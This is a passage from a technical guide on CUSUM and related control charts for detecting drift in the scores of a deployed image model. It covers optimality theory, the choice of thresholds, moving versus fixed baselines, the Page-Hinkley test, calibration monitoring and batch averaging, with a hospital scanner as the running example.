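Likelihood ratios of independent values multiply, so their logarithms add. The log-likelihood ratio for a run of values is therefore $d$ times the sum of $z-d/2$. The CUSUM chart adds up these same $z-d/2$ terms when $k=d/2$, so a CUSUM value of $C$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^{dC}$. In the worked example, $k=0.5$, which matches a one-sigma shift ($d=1$), and the sum reached 5.4. The nine values are therefore $e^{5.4}$, or about 220, times as probable after a one-sigma rise as without one.

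Likelihood ratios also explain the reset. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the chart from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Like the chart, the test multiplies likelihood ratios as values arrive, but it stops when the product is high enough to conclude that there is a shift or low enough to conclude that there is none. To accept a shift wrongly at most 1% of the time and miss a real one at most 10% of the time, an analyst would set these limits at about 90 and 0.1. Someone monitoring a stream can't stop at "no shift", because the shift may still come later. The CUSUM chart instead starts again whenever the product falls below 1, where its logarithm, and so the sum, is zero.

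Restarting the sum is also equivalent to searching for the best starting point. The time of the change is unknown, so one could calculate the evidence for a change at every earlier value and take the largest result. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the CUSUM equals this maximum at every step, even though the chart stores only one number per direction.

A likelihood ratio of 220 would be strong evidence if the nine values had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence when the chart searches the whole stream for such a run. The run length under normal conditions accounts for this search, so it is a better guide to how seriously to take an alarm.

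### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

A chart's detection delay depends on when the change occurs, so anyone who wants to prove that a chart is the fastest must first decide which delay to measure. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that no rule has the smallest expected delay for every possible change time at a given false-alarm rate.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, settled on the worst case. Suppose that the first changed value is number $n$ and that a rule raises its alarm at value number $\tau$. Lorden's measure of delay is

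$$D(\tau)=\sup_{n\ge 1}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_n\!\left[(\tau-n+1)^+\,\middle|\,z_1,\dots,z_{n-1}\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the number of values from the change to the alarm, or zero if the alarm came before the change. $\mathbb{E}_n$ is its average when the change comes at value $n$, given everything the chart plotted before. The "ess sup" is the largest such average over all possible earlier histories, ignoring those with zero probability, and the "sup" is the largest result over all times of change.

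Lorden proved that the CUSUM chart is asymptotically optimal among all rules whose average run length under normal conditions is at least $\gamma$. This means that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. For a shift of $d$ sigma in normally distributed values, both delays grow like $(2/d^2)\log\gamma$, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay to the CUSUM chart.

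Lorden's result left open whether another rule might be better at the false-alarm rates people actually use. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that if $h$ is set so that the run length under normal conditions is exactly $\gamma$, for any $\gamma$ of at least 1, no rule with the same or a longer run length has a smaller worst-case delay. Ritov (1990) gave a second proof in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*.

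A CUSUM chart takes longest to detect a change when the sum is at zero as the change begins, because the sum then has the farthest to climb. The chart starts at zero, so a change at the very first value is a worst case. The delays in the run-length table are for a shift that is present from the start, so they are close to the longest average delays a hospital should expect.

Textbooks sometimes state the theorem too broadly. Bourazas, for example, writes that the chart with $k=d/2$ has the shortest run length after the shift among all charts with the same run length before it, but omits that the theorem is about the worst case. Maghsoodloo describes a variant with a head start, in which the sum begins at half the threshold instead of zero. With $h$ raised slightly to keep the false-alarm rate the same, this variant detects a shift faster than the ordinary chart if the shift is present from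 the first value, but more slowly if the shift comes after the sum has returned to zero.

The theorem also assumes that the values are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known, which may not be true of a stream of image scores. The guarantee covers only a single sum tuned to one size of shift, so a chart tuned to a shift of one sigma is not the best chart for a shift of half a sigma.

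Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic. They describe later work by Moustakides showing that it suits an opponent who watches the data and picks the worst moment to make the change. Hospitals don't time scanner replacements this way. Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure, which still takes the worst time of change but averages over the earlier values, given that no alarm has yet occurred. The CUSUM chart is asymptotically optimal by that measure too, so the justification for using it doesn't depend on assuming an opponent.

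### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

The designer of a chart chooses the size of shift to detect, $d$, and how often a false alarm is acceptable. The shift size gives the allowance, $k=d/2$. The acceptable run length between false alarms then gives the threshold.

David Siegmund's approximation, published in 1985, links the quantities. For one sum, it is

$$\text{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta=d-k,\quad b=h+1.166.$$

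Here $d$ is the actual shift in the direction the sum monitors, and it is zero under normal conditions. The added 1.166 corrects for the sum's tendency to overshoot the threshold. When $d=k$, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the answer is $b^2$.

With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, we have $b=6.166$. Under normal conditions $\Delta=-0.5$, and the formula gives 938 values for one sum. The run lengths of the two sums combine as

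$$\frac{1}{\text{ARL}}=\frac{1}{\text{ARL}^+}+\frac{1}{\text{ARL}^-},$$

so a chart with both sums has half that run length, 469. The exact figure is 465. For a shift of one sigma, $\Delta=0.5$ and the formula gives 10.3, compared with an exact 10.4.

Lowering $h$ from 5 to 4 cuts the run length under normal conditions to about 168 values and the delay for a one-sigma shift to about 8.3. A chart of daily means then detects such a shift about two days sooner, but gives a false alarm about every five and a half months instead of every fifteen. As a rule of thumb for $k=0.5$, each extra unit of $h$ nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds two values to the delay for a one-sigma shift.

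Choosing $k$ also involves a compromise. The next table compares three charts using Siegmund's approximation, with $h$ adjusted to give each a run length of about 469 under normal conditions.

| Shift the chart is tuned to | $k$ | $h$ | Delay at 0.5 sigma | Delay at 1 sigma | Delay at 2 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sigma | 0.25 | 8.46 | 31 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 sigma | 0.5 | 5 | 38 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
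| 2 sigma | 1 | 2.6 | 77 | 14.2 | 3.3 |

Each chart is the fastest of the three at the shift it is tuned to. The middle chart is always close to the fastest, which helps to explain why $k=0.5$ is the common default. The chart tuned to 2 sigma detects that shift less than one value sooner than the middle chart, but takes twice as long to detect a shift of half a sigma. When the size of the shift is uncertain, choosing $k$ somewhat too small is therefore safer than choosing it too large.

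One can also estimate the size of the shift from the data. Lorden studied a version that searches over possible shift sizes as well as possible starting points, and showed that it is asymptotically optimal for all of those sizes at once. Veeravalli and Banerjee note as a drawback that it has no simple step-by-step formula and that the computer has to keep all past values or a long window of them.

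If only one direction matters, the chart needs only one sum, the upper one for Mahalanobis distance or the lower one for cosine similarity. As with the three-sigma rule, this halves the false alarms, so the threshold can be lower. According to Bourazas's table, a single sum with $k=0.5$ needs $h=4.095$ for a run length of 370 under normal conditions. A chart with two sums needs $h=4.77$ for the same run length.

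The hospital's new scanner raised every score by half the standard deviation of single scores. At 100 images a day, the default chart with $h=5$ would detect this change after 38 images on average, within half a day. But it would also raise a false alarm every four or five days, which is too often if each alarm leads to an investigation.

Suppose the hospital accepts one false alarm a year, or one per 36,500 images, and monitors only increases. For a shift of half a sigma, $k$ is 0.25, and Siegmund's approximation gives $h\approx15.7$. The average delay is then about 59 images, still less than a day. A Shewhart limit with the same false-alarm rate would be at about 4 sigma and take about 4,900 images, or seven weeks, to signal.

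This result depends heavily on the scores being independent. Bourazas considers a stream in which each deviation from the mean is half the previous one plus fresh random variation, as might happen when several images of one patient arrive together. A single-sum chart designed for a run length of 200 then has a run length of only 38. Negative dependence, where high values tend to follow low ones, lengthens it to 743. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to past data, use it to predict each value from the previous ones, and plot the prediction errors instead.

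A change in spread can also set off the chart, so an alarm does not prove that the mean has shifted. In another of Bourazas's examples, with the same design, the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, and the average run length drops from 200 to about 15.

Scores with a long right tail cause a similar problem under normal conditions, since a few high values can raise the upper sum sharply. Siegmund's formula assumes a normal distribution, so it underestimates how many false alarms the hospital will get. Simulation avoids this assumption. An analyst can draw long random sequences from held-out scores, run the chart on each, and adjust $h$ until the average run length reaches the target. If neighbouring scores are dependent, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive scores, because drawing single scores at random would destroy the dependence.

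### Dating the change

An alarm comes some time after the change, but the chart also gives an estimate of when the change began. Bourazas dates the change to the first value after the sum that raised the alarm was last at zero. Of all the possible starting points, this one makes the data most probable. In the worked example, the sum was last at zero before the first value, so the estimated start of the change comes before all nine values.

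Maghsoodloo gives a matching estimate of the new mean. If the sum has been above zero for $N$ values and now stands at $C^+$, the estimated shift in sigmas is

$$\hat d=k+\frac{C^+}{N}.$$

For the worked example this is $0.5+5.4/9=1.1$, which is just the average of the nine values.

Both estimates can be well off. Bourazas simulates twenty averages of five measurements each, and the mean rises by 0.45 standard deviations of the averages after the tenth. A chart with $k=0.25$ and $h=5.6$ raises an alarm at the thirteenth average, only three values after the change. The sum is last at zero at the seventh average, so the estimated start is the eighth, three values too early. The eighth, ninth and tenth averages happen to be somewhat high, so the sum starts to climb before the mean changes.

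The estimated shift in that example is 1.4 sigma, about three times the true shift. Such overestimates are common when an alarm comes soon after the shift, because a small shift can trigger an early alarm only if the values that follow it also happen to be high.

The estimated date still helps hospital staff find the cause of an alarm. They can first check for scanner replacements, software updates and new referring clinics around that date, then look earlier and later if they find nothing.

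## Gradual drift and the baseline it is measured against

Maghsoodloo introduces the CUSUM chart as a tool mainly for gradual shifts and trends. But the run lengths and the optimality theorem in the previous section assume that the mean jumps to a new level and stays there, so the chart's performance on drift has to be checked separately. Bissell (1984) noted in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* that run lengths were well documented for step changes, although a genuine signal may well come from a gradual change.

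### How long a ramp takes to detect

Suppose the mean rises by $r$ sigma per period, where each period gives one plotted value, such as a daily mean, and sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted values. After $t$ periods the mean is $rt$ above the baseline. As long as $rt$ is smaller than the allowance $k$, the upper sum tends to fall back to zero, and this phase lasts $k/r$ periods. After a further $s$ periods the mean exceeds the allowance by $rs$, and the sum has grown to about $rs^2/2$. It reaches the threshold $h$ when $s=\sqrt{2h/r}$, so that

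$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{k}{r}+\sqrt{\frac{2h}{r}}.$$

For $r=0.05$, $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, this gives $10+14=24$ periods.

For the three-sigma rule, the chance of a signal grows with every period. With $p(d)$ for the chance that one value signals after a shift of $d$ sigma, the chance of no signal in the first $n$ periods is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(rt)\bigr).$$

At $r=0.05$ this probability drops below one half at period 31, so the median delay is 31 periods. The mean delay is almost the same. On these figures, the CUSUM chart detects the drift only 7 periods sooner than the three-sigma rule, whereas it detected a half-sigma step 117 periods sooner (after 38 periods rather than 155).

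The gap is smaller because the shift keeps growing during a ramp, and the three-sigma rule does reasonably well only once the shift is large. By period 31 the mean has risen by 1.55 sigma, and each value then has a 7% chance of crossing the limit. If the ramp stopped at half a sigma after ten periods, the average delay from that point would again be roughly 155 periods for the three-sigma rule and 38 for the CUSUM.

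The rough formula also makes the CUSUM chart look slower than it is because it ignores noise. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists published run lengths for three charts, each with one upper sum and its own allowance. Their thresholds of 9.66, 5.62 and 3.904 give each chart a false alarm about every 1,730 periods.

| Rise per period, in sigma of the plotted values | Rough formula, $k=0.5$ | Average delay, $k=0.25$ | Average delay, $k=0.5$ | Average delay, $k=0.75$ |
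|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 606 | 231 | 275 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| 0.05 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The formula works well for steep ramps and badly for slow ones. At 0.001 sigma per period, the mean takes 500 periods to reach the allowance, and chance fluctuations usually push the sum over the threshold long before that. At 0.05 sigma per period, the formula overestimates the delay by about 3 periods. A similar correction for $h=5$ lowers the estimate from 24 periods to about 21, so the CUSUM chart's lead over the three-sigma rule is closer to 10 periods than to 7. Gan's figures from 1992, which Knoth also lists, are similar. With $k=0.25$ and $h=8$, the average delay is 21.4 periods at 0.05 sigma per period and 52 at 0.01.

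A ramp has no single shift size $d$, so the rule $k=d/2$ doesn't directly apply. The results in the table suggest using a smaller allowance for slower ramps. But the default, $k=0.5$, is never more than about a fifth slower than the best of the three allowances, so it is a reasonable choice when the speed of the drift is unknown.

A fair comparison between rules needs equal false-alarm rates. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compares several charts on ramps, including an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. An EWMA chart plots an average in which each value's weight shrinks by a constant factor with every new value, so it combines past and current values, much as a CUSUM chart does. In the figures that Knoth lists in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, a suitably tuned EWMA chart and the CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$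 have delays within a tenth of each other on slow and moderate ramps. The EWMA column below is therefore a fair guide to the CUSUM chart too.

All three charts in the table give a false signal about every 465 periods, the same as the CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. The plain Shewhart rule has this false-signal rate when its limits are set at 3.07 sigma. Knoth lists the results for the two Shewhart charts.

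| Rise per period, in sigma of the plotted values | Shewhart rule | Shewhart rule with the four-of-five run rule | EWMA chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 105 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 73 | 54 |
| 0.032 | 44 | 34 | 26 |
| 0.056 | 29 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.32 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The EWMA chart detects slow ramps a little less than twice as fast as the Shewhart rule, compared with four times as fast for small steps. If daily means rise by 0.0056 sigma a day, it still signals two months earlier than the Shewhart rule. At 0.01 sigma a day, the mean has risen by 0.54 sigma when the EWMA chart signals and by 0.96 sigma when the Shewhart rule does. The run rule closes about half the gap between them. When the mean rises by a full sigma per period, there is no practical difference between the three methods.

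These delays are for a ramp that begins at the first plotted value, but the starting point makes little difference. Knoth reports simulations of another EWMA chart in which the average delay for a ramp of 0.1 sigma per period was 13.0 periods when the ramp began at the first value and 12.8 when it began at the 51st.

All of these comparisons assume that the spread stays constant while the mean moves. In *Detecting selected non-random patterns with individuals control charts*, Jobe and Pokojovy (2021) dropped this assumption and preferred sets of run rules to both the Shewhart and the CUSUM chart for patterns with reduced variation, since a trend is easiest to see when the values scatter little around it. This matters if a hospital's scores become more uniform as they drift, for example because one scanner model replaces several. Otherwise the usual ranking holds. The CUSUM chart suits gradual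 drift because it is good at detecting small shifts and a ramp begins as one, but no theorem shows that it is the best possible chart for a ramp.

### A moving baseline follows the drift

So far the baseline has been fixed. Many monitoring systems instead compare each new value with an average of recent ones. This seems sensible when the stream changes for harmless reasons, but during a ramp the average rises too.

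Take a baseline that is the mean of the previous $w$ periods. On average those periods lie $(w+1)/2$ periods in the past, so once the window lies entirely within the ramp, the measured shift is

$$r\,\frac{w+1}{2}.$$

With a 30-period window and $r=0.01$, this is 0.155 sigma. It stays at that value however long the drift lasts, well below an allowance of 0.5. After a year of daily means, the true shift is 3.65 sigma, but the upper sum still has no tendency to rise. If we ignore the noise in the moving average, Siegmund's approximation gives an alarm about every 255 periods, compared with 465 with no drift. With a fixed baseline, a CUSUM chart detects the same ramp after about 60 periods.

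The measured shift would exceed an allowance of 0.5 if the mean rose by more than 0.032 sigma per period, or if the window were longer than 99 periods. An operator who needs a moving baseline can also leave a gap between the window and the present. A gap of 60 periods raises the measured shift in the example from 0.155 to 0.755 sigma.

A moving baseline also hides steps, though more slowly. After a one-sigma step, the 30-period average absorbs a thirtieth of the change with each new value. The measured shift stays above 0.5 sigma for only about 15 periods, during which the upper sum gains about 4 sigma on average. The threshold is 5, so the chart raises an alarm only if random variation pushes the sum higher before the baseline catches up.

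If both the mean and the standard deviation are calculated from the window, one anomaly can cause the three-sigma rule to miss another. One value 10 sigma above the rest roughly doubles the standard deviation of a 30-value window. Until that value leaves the window, a second anomaly at 5 sigma has a standardised value of about 2.2, so the rule does not flag it. Leaving flagged values out of the window prevents this.

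Replacing the baseline at intervals has much the same effect as moving it continuously. Suppose that on the first of each month, a hospital takes the mean of the previous 30 days as its new baseline. With $r=0.01$, the measured shift rises from 0.155 sigma on the first day to 0.445 on the thirtieth and then drops back, so it never reaches the allowance. Comparing each new baseline with the previous one helps little, because they differ by 0.3 sigma and the standard error of that difference is 0.26. If the hospital instead compares each new baseline with the original, the difference after six months is 1.8 sigma, about seven standard errors.

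The choice of baseline depends on what the chart is for. A fixed baseline shows whether the inputs still resemble the validation data. A moving baseline shows only whether the inputs have changed recently, but a model can fail just as badly if the change happened a year ago.

### The Page-Hinkley test

Moving baselines are common in machine learning partly because of the Page-Hinkley test, named after E. S. Page and D. V. Hinkley, who studied cumulative sums in 1971. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) found that writers on drift in machine learning use this name, while writers on quality control hardly ever cite Hinkley. They mention a survey that lists the test among the ten most popular methods of its kind.

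The test uses a running total without a reset. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th value, $\mu_0$ for the baseline mean and $K$ for the allowance in the original units, the total and the test statistic are

$$T_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i-\mu_0-K),\qquad U_t=T_t-\min_{0\le i\le t}T_i,$$

where $T_0=0$. The test signals when the total has climbed more than a set amount above its lowest point so far. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the CUSUM chart in the same way, as the height of a sum above its past minimum.

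The two versions are identical. The lowest point up to time $t$ is either the earlier lowest point or the new total $T_t$, whichever is lower. If the new total is lower, $U_t$ is zero. Otherwise the lowest point stays where it was, and $U_t$ differs from $U_{t-1}$ by the latest term. Hence

$$U_t=\max\left(0,\;U_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-K\right),$$

which is the upper sum of a CUSUM chart. Resetting the sum to zero and measuring from its lowest point amount to the same thing.

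The practical difference is in how $\mu_0$ is set. In quality control it is a target or an estimate from an earlier set of stable data. In machine learning, Franck and colleagues report, it is most often the average of all values so far, including the current one. This average includes much older values than a 30-period window does, so it hides less of the drift. If a ramp begins with the first value, the average rises half as fast as the values do, and the measured shift is about half the true one. A ramp of 0.01 sigma per period is then measured as about 0.005. Ignoring noise in the average, the detection delay with $k=0.5$ and $h=5.62$ grows from about 62 periods to about 99.

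The more history there is before a step, the more slowly the running average absorbs it. If a one-sigma step follows 30 ordinary values, the measured shift falls to half a sigma after another 30 values. After 1,000 ordinary values, the same drop takes another 1,000. A running average is therefore nearly as good as a fixed baseline when there is a long, stable history, but a newly deployed model doesn't have one.

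Including the current value in the average adds a smaller distortion, because the value pulls the average toward itself and reduces its own deviation, by a tenth in the case of the tenth value. Quality engineers use a similar method, the self-starting chart, which updates its estimates as data arrive but typically compares each value only with earlier ones. Franck and colleagues consider this the more reasonable choice.

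Some versions of the test also use a forgetting factor that gives older values less weight. One software package sets it to 0.9999 by default, so a value from 10,000 observations ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. Franck and colleagues say it is unclear how such a factor would be used. A smaller factor would discount older values faster and bring back the problem of the moving window.

They also found little or no discussion of the ordinary variation of the data in this literature. An allowance and a threshold can only be interpreted relative to that variation. For example, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, in the units of the score, equal 0.125 and 1.25 sigma for distance scores with a sigma of 4, and false alarms come every few values. For cosine similarities with a sigma of 0.02, the same settings equal 25 and 250 sigma, and the test will never signal. Standardising the values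 first solves both problems.

### A baseline that comes from the model's own predictions

Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM chart that takes its baseline from the model. It monitors calibration, which is how well the model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the images it gives a 70% chance of showing a vehicle do show one. The chart extends one that Steiner and colleagues published in 2000, which monitors surgical results and adjusts for how ill each patient was.

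For each prediction $p$, the chart compares two hypotheses. One is that $p$ is right, and the other is that the true probability is

$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

The user chooses $\delta$ and $\gamma$ to describe the kind of error to detect. With $\delta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the true odds are twice the predicted odds, so a prediction of 0.2 should have been 0.33. The chart adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the sum and resets the sum to zero if it falls below zero. For a prediction of 0.2, the sum rises by 0.51 if the event happens and falls by 0.18 if it doesn't. For a calibrated model, the average change is negative.

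The sum's normal spread changes with the predictions, which vary from case to case, so the chart recalculates its limit at every step. It simulates thousands of outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, and sets the limit so that only a small, preset share of the simulated sums exceeds it. In simulations where the chart was designed to give one false alarm every 200 periods, it took 37 periods on average to detect a doubling of the odds with one outcome per period, and about 20 with three outcomes per period.

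Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on an image classifier that separates vehicles from animals. They left birds and airplanes out of training and recalibration, and monitored 3,500 images that contained neither. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or airplanes. The chart gave no false alarms before the change and signalled at image 3,533, the 33rd after it.

This was a sudden change that affected half the stream, and they acknowledge that detection may take longer if new kinds of object appear gradually. Detection also depended on the choice of $\delta$ and $\gamma$. Of four charts with different settings, only two detected the change.

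With this kind of baseline, the sum does not climb when a hospital sees more sick patients in winter, as long as the model correctly predicts more disease. However, the chart needs the correct answer for every case it plots, which a chart of input scores does not.

### A fixed baseline from too few data

A fixed baseline does not absorb drift, but it has to be estimated. The mean of 30 independent periods has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{30}$ sigma, or about 0.18 sigma. If the estimate is too low, every later deviation from it is too high by the same amount, and the CUSUM chart accumulates this error as it would a small lasting shift.

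If the baseline mean is off by 0.25 sigma, the CUSUM chart's average run length under normal conditions drops from the 465 periods that JMP gives to 139. For the three-sigma rule, it drops only from 370 to 281. About one in six baselines of 30 periods have an error at least this large in either direction. With a lower CUSUM threshold of $h=4$, the same error cuts the run length from 168 periods to 74, according to 1982 results by Lucas and Crosier reproduced on RDocumentation, a site for software manuals.

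The table shows what happens if the estimated mean is off by one standard error, calculated with Siegmund's approximation for the CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$.

| Periods in the baseline | Standard error of the mean, in sigma of the plotted values | Periods between false alarms, CUSUM chart | Periods between false signals, three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 214 | 317 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 351 | 353 |
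| 400 | 0.05 | 433 | 366 |
| No error | 0 | 465 | 370 |

Because a CUSUM chart is sensitive to small shifts, it is also sensitive to small errors in its baseline, and it cannot distinguish the two. Lowering the allowance $k$ to catch slower ramps makes this problem worse, so it also requires a longer baseline.

An error in the estimated mean can also delay detection. If the estimate is 0.25 sigma too high, a true rise of 0.5 sigma looks like a rise of 0.25 sigma, and the average delay increases from 38 periods to 139.

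The standard deviation is uncertain too. When it is estimated from 30 periods, its standard error is about 13% of its value. If the estimate is 13% too low, the limits of the three-sigma rule really lie at 2.61 sigma, and its run length drops from 370 periods to 110. The CUSUM chart's run length drops proportionally slightly less, from 465 to about 150. So although the three-sigma rule tolerates errors in the mean better than the CUSUM chart does, it is not generally the safer choice when data are scarce.

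Zwetsloot and colleagues write that charts generally need impractically large samples to perform as if the baseline were known exactly. A self-starting chart can begin with only a few values, but they note that its performance depends on the early estimates and that its assumptions can be impossible to verify. They mention the advice to add a proper retrospective analysis once enough data are available.

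They also recommend regularly checking whether the baseline still fits recent data that caused no signal, and updating it if the fit is poor and the process appears stable. For slow drift, the absence of a signal is weak evidence of stability, as the hospital with monthly updates shows. Each update should therefore require someone to compare the new baseline with the original and decide that the difference is harmless. When small changes have no practical importance, Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which also makes the chart less sensitive to errors in the baseline.

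### Patterns that look like drift

Even an exact baseline fails if ordinary values depend on one another. Correlation caused so many false alarms in Bourazas's example because neighbouring deviations no longer cancel. For a long run of $n$ values with correlation $\varphi$ between neighbours, the variance of the plain sum is not $n$ but about

$$n\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

With $\varphi=0.5$ the variance of the sum is $3n$, so the sum wanders about 1.7 times as far as with independent values. The three-sigma rule is much less affected because the same share of values still lies outside its limits, although the false flags tend to come in clusters.

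Weekly patterns have a milder effect. Suppose a hospital's daily mean score is 0.4 sigma below its overall average on weekdays and 1 sigma above it at weekends, when most patients are emergencies. With $k=0.5$, each weekend adds about 1 sigma to the upper sum, and the following weekdays remove it. The sum therefore doesn't build up from week to week, but every Sunday it is about 1 sigma closer to a false alarm.

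Seasonal shifts are a bigger problem because they last longer. Suppose the mean follows a smooth yearly wave that peaks in winter at 0.8 sigma above the annual average. The mean then stays above an allowance of 0.5 sigma for about 104 days in a row, and the upper sum gains about 20 sigma in that time, four times the usual threshold. The chart will raise an alarm every winter because the inputs have changed, even though nothing needs repair. If the hospital estimated its baseline in summer, the winter shift would look twice as large.

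One remedy is again to model the pattern and chart the prediction errors, or residuals. For the weekly pattern, this means subtracting each weekday's average. Such a model needs more data than a single mean. In a 30-day baseline, each weekday occurs only four or five times, so its average has a standard error of about half a sigma, which is more than the weekday effect in the example. A yearly pattern needs several years of data, because in a single year a rise in autumn could be either seasonal or the beginning of a drift.

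For correlated values, the simplest residual is the deviation minus $\varphi$ times the previous deviation. This removes the false alarms caused by the correlation, but also part of any real shift. With $\varphi=0.5$, a lasting shift of one sigma appears at nearly full size in the first residual, but only half of it remains in later residuals because the previous value has shifted too. The residuals also vary less, so the remaining shift is 0.58 of their standard deviation. A CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ then takes about 28 values to detect it instead of 10. Much of this delay is unavoidable, because correlated values carry less information about the mean than independent ones.

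The model can also be too flexible. If it includes a trend, or if someone refits it every month, its predictions will follow a ramp just as a moving average does, and the residuals will look normal throughout.

The other remedy is to leave the values unchanged and raise the threshold, using the previous section's simulation with blocks of past scores. The blocks should be much longer than the time over which values stay correlated. If the values have a weekly pattern, the blocks should also consist of whole weeks and all start on the same weekday.

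This method needs no model, but every pattern it accounts for raises the threshold and so slows detection. It suits short-lived correlation and weekly cycles better than seasons, since a block would have to cover a whole year to contain a full seasonal cycle. It also depends on the past data being free of drift. If the scores were already rising slowly when the hospital collected them, the resampled streams will contain parts of that rise, and the analyst will raise $h$ until the chart rarely flags it.

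## What averaging a batch hides and reveals

Most of the charts in the previous section plotted one value per period, such as the day's mean score. *A Review of Some Sampling and Aggregation Strategies* (Zwetsloot and Woodall, 2021) describes grouping data over fixed intervals like this as very common. Averaging almost erases a single odd image but makes a small change common to all images much easier to see.

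### The spread of a batch mean

If $n$ scores are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the batch mean, whose standard deviation is therefore

$$\sigma_{\bar x}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a hospital with 100 images a day, the daily mean has a tenth of the spread of single scores.

Suppose one of the day's 100 images scores 10 sigma above the baseline, where sigma is the standard deviation of a single score. It raises the daily mean by 10/100, or 0.1 sigma, which is one standard deviation of the batch mean. About 16% of ordinary days have a mean at least that high, so the image would not stand out on the chart. It would have to score 30 sigma above the baseline to have an even chance of triggering the three-sigma rule.

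Now suppose every image's score shifts by 0.3 sigma, where sigma is the standard deviation of a single score. The daily mean shifts by the same amount, which is three standard deviations of the batch mean, so the three-sigma rule raises an alarm after two days on average. The table shows how both effects depend on batch size.

| Images per batch | Effect of one image 10 sigma out, in sigma of the batch mean | Chance that this batch signals | Effect of a 0.3-sigma shift in every image, in sigma of the batch mean | Images until the shift is detected | Images between false signals |
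|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.3 | 253 | 370 |
| 25 | 2 | 16% | 1.5 | 374 | 9,250 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 3 | 200 | 37,000 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 6 | 400 | 148,000 |

The rule on single images seems to detect the shift fairly quickly, but it signals almost as often when nothing has changed. Its limits would have to be at 4.2 sigma to give as few false signals as the chart of daily means. It would then need about 19,000 images, or more than six months, to detect the shift.

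Whether a shift counts as small depends on what the chart plots. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the usual convention, which treats shifts of up to one standard error of the plotted mean as small and shifts of more than three as large. They add that these labels refer to statistical significance, not practical importance. With 10,000 images in a batch, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in the individual scores moves the batch mean by three standard errors, but it may well be harmless.

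Averaging also makes skewed scores less of a problem, because means of many independent values are close to normally distributed even when the values are not. If scores are exponentially distributed, applying the three-sigma rule to each image's score gives a false signal every 55 images on average. Applying it to means of 100 scores gives one about every 310 batches, close to the 370 for a normal distribution.

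### Limits in the wrong units

The limits for the mean of a batch of $n$ scores are $\mu\pm3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single scores. *XCHART Statement*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, gives this formula. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* explains that the sigma in "3-sigma limits" always means the standard error of the plotted statistic.

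An easy mistake is to draw $\mu\pm3\sigma$ limits calculated from single scores on a chart of daily means. With 100 images a day, these limits are ten times too wide, at 30 sigma of the batch mean. About 30 of the day's 100 chest X-rays would have to be replaced by knees scoring 10 sigma out before the mean reached the limit. A CUSUM chart has the same problem if its allowance is half a sigma of single scores, which equals 5 sigma of the batch mean. The 0.3-sigma shift is smaller than this allowance, so it would never build up.

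*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the radiology study discussed earlier, describes using one three-sigma range, based on the mean and standard deviation of familiar images, for both single images and a day's batch. Anyone who follows that description literally will make this mistake.

The opposite mistake, applying limits meant for daily means to single images, is easier to notice because it would flag 76% of ordinary images. Limits that are too wide produce few alarms, so the chart looks the same as it would if the inputs were normal.

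Batches of different sizes need different limits. If only 25 images arrive on a Sunday, the mean has twice the standard deviation it has on a day with 100, so the limits should be twice as wide. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) gives an example using monthly averages of long-term blood glucose in children at a Danish diabetes clinic. In April 2020, the first month of the COVID-19 lockdown, far fewer children than usual came to the clinic. That month's average was above the upper limit when the limits weren't adjusted for the number of patients, but within the limits when they were. A CUSUM chart needs the same correction, made by dividing each batch's deviation by the standard deviation of the mean for that batch size before adding it to the sum.

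### When batches vary more than the formula says

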